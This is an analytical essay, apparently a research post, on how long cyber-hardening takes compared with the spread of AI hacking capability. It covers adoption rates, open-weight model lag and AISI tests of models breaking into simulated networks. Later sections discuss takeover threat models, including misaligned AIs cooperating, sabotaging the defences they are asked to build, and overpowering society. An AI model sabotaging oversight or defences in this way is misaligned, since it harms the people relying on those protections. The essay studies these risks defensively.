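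In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to doubt that such help will spread quickly. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting those products adopted each have their own speed limit. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

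Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments apply directly to hardening. First, much of what an organisation knows is not written down. If only one administrator knows that the payroll system depends on an old server, an AI agent working from the documents could cause an outage. Second, developers can't let a system learn by making mistakes freely when those mistakes have serious consequences. They say this is why self-driving cars took more than two decades, while a program could master chess in hours by playing against itself. An agent that changes the settings of a power station faces a similar constraint.

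The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster AI progress than they do. The paper argues that they look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In the logistic formula, those two figures give a 10-90 time of 1.6 years.

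These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, which is a weak test of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those data are old, and use has grown since. Even so, growth in individual use may not show how quickly organisations can harden their systems, since a doctor can try a chatbot without anyone's permission but can't update the hospital's servers.

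The AI Futures Project is probably right that eager adopters will determine how soon AI changes the world. But slow adopters also matter for security, because attackers can look for whoever is still unprotected. Attackers are among the eager adopters too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker doesn't need to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

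*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, objects that electricity is the wrong comparison for a technology that imitates thinking, and that slow adoption by institutions "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That is a fair criticism of using adoption speed to judge how transformative AI is, but a hardening effort has to work through those same institutions because they own many of the machines that need hardening.

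The AI Futures Project also argues that superintelligent AI could remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This might be true, but it is little help to people who want to finish hardening before such a system exists.

### Could it go more slowly?

The six-year figure comes from HTTPS, the only one of the five technologies first compared here that has passed 90 per cent on a broad measure of use. The fitted curve therefore leaves out the chance of failure. If a planner thinks a new measure is equally likely to spread like HTTPS or to stall like DNSSEC, the chance that it reaches 90 per cent within ten years is at most a half.

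Hardening also requires many changes, not just one like HTTPS. Suppose a system is safe only if its owner has made five changes, and each has independently reached 90 per cent of systems. Then only 59 per cent of systems (0.9^5) have all five. For 90 per cent to have all five, each change has to reach 97.9 per cent. At the rate fitted to HTTPS, a change takes 5.7 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of systems, and 7.8 years to go from 10 to 97.9 per cent.

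More than 59 per cent of owners would have all five changes, because those who make one are more likely to make the others. But the calculation assumes that all five rollouts run at once. If the same overworked staff had to do them one after another, five rollouts of 5.7 years each would take more than 28 years.

Ninety per cent may also be too low a target, since attackers can choose among the systems that remain unprotected. If safety requires 99 per cent coverage, getting there from 10 per cent would take 8.7 years on the HTTPS curve. Even that is optimistic, because HTTPS's actual share levelled off below 99 per cent on several platforms.

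Both sets of objections are partly right, but they apply to different systems. Greater danger and AI labour could speed up work at a bank or a software company, which can test a change and reverse it. They will do less for a factory whose controllers have no update mechanism, so a single estimate of how long hardening would take would hide this difference.

### Ranges by type of change

The ranges below show how long adoption would take to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the systems concerned. They are judgements based on the past cases, not statistical confidence intervals.

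| Type of change | Closest past cases | 10-90 time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company changes software that it can update remotely | Chrome's HTTP warning, post-quantum key agreement in browsers | 1 month to 3 years | The change is ready, breaks very little and works on existing devices |
| Many organisations make a change that protects each of them straight away | HTTPS, chip cards, phishing-resistant logins at work | 4 to 8 years | Tools are cheap, and browsers, customers or penalties add pressure |
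| Organisations benefit only if others also change | IPv6, DNSSEC | 13 to 30 years, or never | Nobody can make the change for many owners at once |
| Developers replace old code in widely used libraries | Android, Bun | 5 to more than 10 years | AI translates the code, but people still check it and users still have to switch |
| Owners replace equipment that can't take updates | Unsupported routers and firewalls | 8 to 21 years | Equipment lasts about ten years and no rule forces early replacement |

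The lower end of the first range comes from Chrome's warning, which reached all users within about a month. Post-quantum key agreement took longer because several browser makers had to switch it on, but at its growth rate since early 2024, going from 10% to 90% adoption would take only a little over two years. AI is most useful for this type of change because nearly all the work is engineering and testing.

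For changes that many organisations make separately, a fixed deadline with serious consequences for missing it could cut the time to about two years, as the year 2000 repair suggests. Few hardening measures will have a deadline as immovable as that one. AI agents that carried out the migration could shorten the time similarly, but nobody has yet shown this on a large scale.

The third range uses the IPv6 fits for the whole record and for the latest year. A single decision can take a change out of this category, as happened with the Chinese registry's route signing.

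The range for old code is the least certain. Bun went from translation to general release within about four months, so a single well-tested program can take well under a year. Android's improvement took about six years, even though one company controlled the code. Neglected libraries will probably take longer, and old copies can remain in other products.

The range for equipment comes from two assumptions about replacement. If owners replace a tenth of the original devices every year, the share replaced goes from 10 to 90 per cent in eight years. If they replace a tenth of the remaining old devices every year, it takes 21 years, because fewer are replaced each year. A rule like the one for US federal agencies' edge devices could shorten this greatly, but applying it to every small business would be expensive and hard to enforce.

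All five ranges leave out the time before adoption reaches 10 per cent, which was many years for HTTPS and IPv6. AI may shorten that time if it makes new protections cheap enough to try. The ranges also leave out the last 10 per cent of adoption, where many systems have no owner paying attention.

In Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan divide systems in a similar way. They expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, especially for phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch and check. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems, and warn of "a few years of constant hacks" before software makers patch continuously. A few years fits the first range and the faster part of the second. Owners will probably need longer to secure equipment they have to replace, unless they can isolate it in the meantime.

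## Can hardening finish before dangerous AI capability arrives?

Some AI is already dangerously good at hacking, so it is too late for hardening to finish before that happens. It almost certainly won't finish before anyone can download such an AI, since freely available models are only about four to seven months behind the best ones. It might finish before an AI could overpower society, but forecasts of when that could happen differ by many years, and the outcome also depends on questions we can't answer with adoption figures.

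### Three meanings of "arrives"

A dangerous capability arrives, in the narrowest sense, when one developer has it. OpenAI reached that point by its own standard in September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in, which AISI hardened with a security firm's help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research department's Windows systems in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

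The test favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, no security staff were looking for intruders, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Most attackers can't get a developer's best model with its safeguards off, so they get the capability when an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, reaches the same level. That usually takes a few months.

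By the strictest definition, dangerous capability arrives when a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could overpower society. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and in the worse ending almost everyone dies in mid-2030. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), wrote in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that his team didn't expect events to move quite that fast.

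*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) described a slower path, in which AI would be able to do the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s. This assumed that the length of task AI could complete alone would keep doubling about every seven months. The research group METR has since found a faster doubling time of about 4.2 months, measured from late 2024, according to *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026). At that rate, Buterin's ten-year timeline would shrink to six years, ending in about 2031. But an AI that can work alone for a long time may not be able to overpower society, and some people think today's methods will never produce original thought.

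| What "arrives" means | Possible date | Time left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer has a model that is dangerous at hacking | September 2026, by OpenAI's standard | None |
| Anyone can download a model as capable as Astra | January to April 2027, if the recent lag holds | One to four months |
| A misaligned AI could overpower society | Mid-2030 in *AI 2027*, much later in slower forecasts | Three and a half years to more than a decade |

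### How long is the adaptation buffer?

The adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer ends because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

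Toner therefore thinks trying to keep a given ability out of everyone's hands forever is a mistake. Governments might be able to monitor the few companies that can train the most advanced models, but they would have to monitor more and more people to keep last year's abilities from spreading.

Researchers measure the buffer by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a new open-weight model and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 with 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, matched closed models from February, a lag of four months. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

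Other groups have found similar lags. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in offensive hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 on another index of general ability.

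| What researchers tested | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (AISI) | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Offensive hacking (Lyptus Research) | Early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
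| General ability (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. But the private benchmarks it used for comparison may overstate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, which can make the models perform worse.

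AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jump in hacking ability, which came in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were older than those two.

A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, gave an early indication in July of how long the buffer might last. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten that spring. The buffer before an open-weight model could complete the attack at all was therefore under four months, but Kimi K3 still could not do so reliably. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5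 for the best US models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run its own code, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks in the tests. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched.

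A model can become more dangerous after its release. In Lyptus's tests, one model completed tasks 3.1 hours long half the time, and a larger computing budget raised that length to 10.5 hours. Toner worries that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

### What can defenders do in a few months?

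A buffer of four to seven months is much shorter than most rollouts on record. The table below assumes that a protection already on 10 or 50 per cent of systems spreads at the growth rate fitted to HTTPS. The last two rows add the extra year or two that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped in September 2026 that a slowdown would provide.

| Time available | Coverage if it starts at 10% | Coverage if it starts at 50% |
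|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13% | 56% |
| 7 months | 15% | 61% |
| 4 months plus 1 year | 24% | 74% |
| 7 months plus 2 years | 45% | 88% |

An extra two years would help much more than the buffer alone, especially with protections that are already spreading. It still wouldn't be enough time for a new protection to reach half of all systems.

Some changes can be made within a few months, as Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites and China's route signing were. By Tuskira's estimate, a single fix can be too, provided the machine takes updates. A company that uses the buffer to find flaws in its own remotely updated software can therefore finish useful work before attackers have the same tools, but a water utility that has to replace its controllers can't finish in that time.

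Each new level of AI ability starts another buffer, so the attacks defenders must prepare for keep getting stronger. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A rollout as fast as that of HTTPS takes about 5.7 years. If the trend held that long, task length would double twelve times, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. That is too long to count on the trend continuing, but the trend is still a reason to prefer protections that rule out a kind of attack, as passkeys do with fake login pages, over ones that only make an attack more work.

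Toner gives two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the release of open-weight equivalents, or researchers can forecast a dangerous ability before it appears, so that defenders can start earlier. Forecasting has been difficult so far. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI could do was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the revised trend.

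Slowing down only the leading companies might not lengthen the buffer. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind and the leaders stop for a year. Open-weight models would catch up after six months. Defenders would still gain time because the next dangerous ability would arrive later, but it may come from a developer that publishes its weights immediately. A slowdown would preserve the buffer only if it included open-weight developers too.

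Buterin favours slowing AI development and thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced computer chips, since the technology that makes hardware more secure could also help countries check that others are complying. He worries most that armed forces would demand an exemption and carry on alone.

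Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, warn that defenders can waste whatever time they gain. They compare this to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because many old people were poorly vaccinated. Restricting models also delays useful products and makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers claim. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to spend the time turning AI models into tools that hospitals and utilities can use, and sending engineers to install them.

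### Could defenders move as fast as a superintelligent attacker?

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to comparing an AI-speed attack with a human-speed defence. He expects slower progress than *AI 2027* does, but his argument takes the scenario's technology for granted:

1. In the scenario, AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029 and is transforming the world's industry by 2030.
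2. An economy that can do this can also install protective equipment very quickly, so today's slow institutions are a poor guide to how fast defenders could act.
3. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by then.
4. These defences don't have to be perfect. If an attack is likely to fail even partly, an AI that already holds a powerful position has a good reason not to try it.

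Buterin applies the same reasoning to software. If only an attacker had a superhuman bug-finder, they would find many flaws at first. But if such tools were openly available, developers would run them before every release and find the flaws themselves. Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most security experts, but he argues that if millions of superintelligent programmers couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

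His argument holds only if no single AI controls every country's police and defences, can disable them all at once by hacking, or can persuade people that defence is unnecessary.

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared in time, but he doubts that there would be a friendly AI. He expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or drive them out of business, so that the same few AI systems develop nearly all the new technology. He thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the lead, but at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects making it trustworthy to take more than three months.

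The measured lag of open-weight models, four to seven months, is close to the lead that Kokotajlo considers too big. But if AI were speeding up its own development and progress were ten times as fast as today, a model four months behind would be missing the equivalent of 40 months of today's progress. The published figures also compare only released models, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

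Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag seems tolerable because an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. This argument is good if the attacker needs new factories and robots, but weaker if the attacker can take over machines already installed, many of which are the old devices that take longest to harden.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski objects that the defences would come from the same AI systems that people need protection from. If the best systems are misaligned and cooperating, they can leave out any defence that would stop them, or build a version that doesn't work. Buterin's conclusion would therefore require many more independent developers than the scenario has. Demski adds that even this might not be enough, because companies train their models with similar methods and data.

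Davidson suggests that the developer's staff could check for sabotage by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own 50. If the AI missed an excellent idea, the staff would have evidence of sabotage and could train it not to do so again. Kokotajlo thinks the evidence would be too ambiguous to unite people against a system that their leaders trusted, though he accepts that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and was determined to build defences. Davidson concedes that a company probably wouldn't make the effort.

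Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think hardening would fail even if people tried very hard. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they call hardening the whole world against even the foreseeable attacks "the most difficult thing humanity has ever done". They give two reasons success wouldn't be enough. First, an AI that could repair the internet well enough to leave no gap a superintelligence could find would almost surely be dangerous itself. Second, a superintelligence able to do any good in the world could also do harm. If it couldn't get through a secure network, it might found a religion, buy robots and have them build a laboratory, or use a method nobody has thought of.

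The second reason is harder to answer. Hardening closes particular routes of attack, but people wouldn't build a powerful AI unless they wanted it to have some influence over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

### Which of these disputes can adoption data inform?

Past rollouts are relevant to Buterin's claim about speed because most of the delay came from owners who had no reason to act or couldn't replace their equipment. Better engineering would have removed little of it. If people still own the buildings in 2030 and have to agree to the sensors, the second-strongest AI will face similar delays, although an emergency could shorten them. Past rollouts are a poor guide if AI systems can refit buildings without asking anyone, but people would then have given up much of their control over those systems, which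 is what worries Kokotajlo and Demski.

Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI will naturally keep ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He thinks people rarely prepare defences in advance. DNSSEC fits this view, since most domain owners have ignored it for two decades. Post-quantum encryption is a counterexample, because browser makers and Cloudflare used it to protect most human traffic to Cloudflare before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old method. People can prepare early when a few companies are able to do the work for everyone else.

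We can't learn from adoption figures whether an AI will be trustworthy, whether several misaligned ones would cooperate, whether one company will absorb its rivals, or whether a superintelligence could find a route of attack nobody had considered. Toner limits her case for adaptation buffers for a similar reason. Societies have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than people.

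### Hardening the most important systems first

Defenders who can't protect everything in time can still prevent much of the harm by first protecting the targets where an attack would do the most damage. Suppose a country has 100 power and water companies. A successful attack on any of the ten largest would cost €1 billion, and an attack on any of the others €10 million. If attackers hit all of them, the damage would be €10.9 billion. Fully protecting the ten largest would prevent €10 billion of that, or 92 per cent. If the protection stopped only half of the attacks on those ten, it would prevent about 46 per cent of the damage.

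The example leaves out attackers who switch to easier targets and failures that spread between companies. But it shows why the share of systems covered is a poor measure of success when some systems matter far more than others. In a few months, sending engineers to ten companies is also more realistic than persuading a hundred.

Ee and Kraprayoon would start by hardening energy, water, transport and communications, and the systems that control nuclear weapons. They would also consider how long each would take to recover, since some parts of a power grid may be back within hours but a damaged water plant could take days. Shared technology is another priority. Citing the security firm Mandiant, they note that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks. Cloud and security companies could also protect many organisations at once because they already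 serve many customers.

Hardening infrastructure is urgent partly because its current defences may contribute little to its safety. Steve Newman argues in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* that major attacks are rare mainly because the governments capable of them hold back. A criminal group with a downloaded model might not hold back. Where hardening would take too long, operators can prepare to limit the damage, for example with the spare capacity and rapid repair plans that Bernardi and colleagues suggest.

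Commentators disagree about how much partial hardening would help against a misaligned superintelligence. Buterin thinks it could deter an attack by making a clean victory unlikely. Kokotajlo accepts that such defences might prevent a sudden, total defeat, but doesn't think they would win the war that followed. In his example, France could have an unhackable power grid and still lose to an army of robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would attack in another way.

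Partial hardening could be more useful against AI that is good at hacking but far from superintelligent. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's older model, failed every time on Zero Energy, so the network's defences held until the next generation of models. Zero Energy also had nobody watching for intruders, even though breaking in took 15 hours or more. Haigh said the test didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. A power company can hire people to watch its network sooner than it can replace its controllers.
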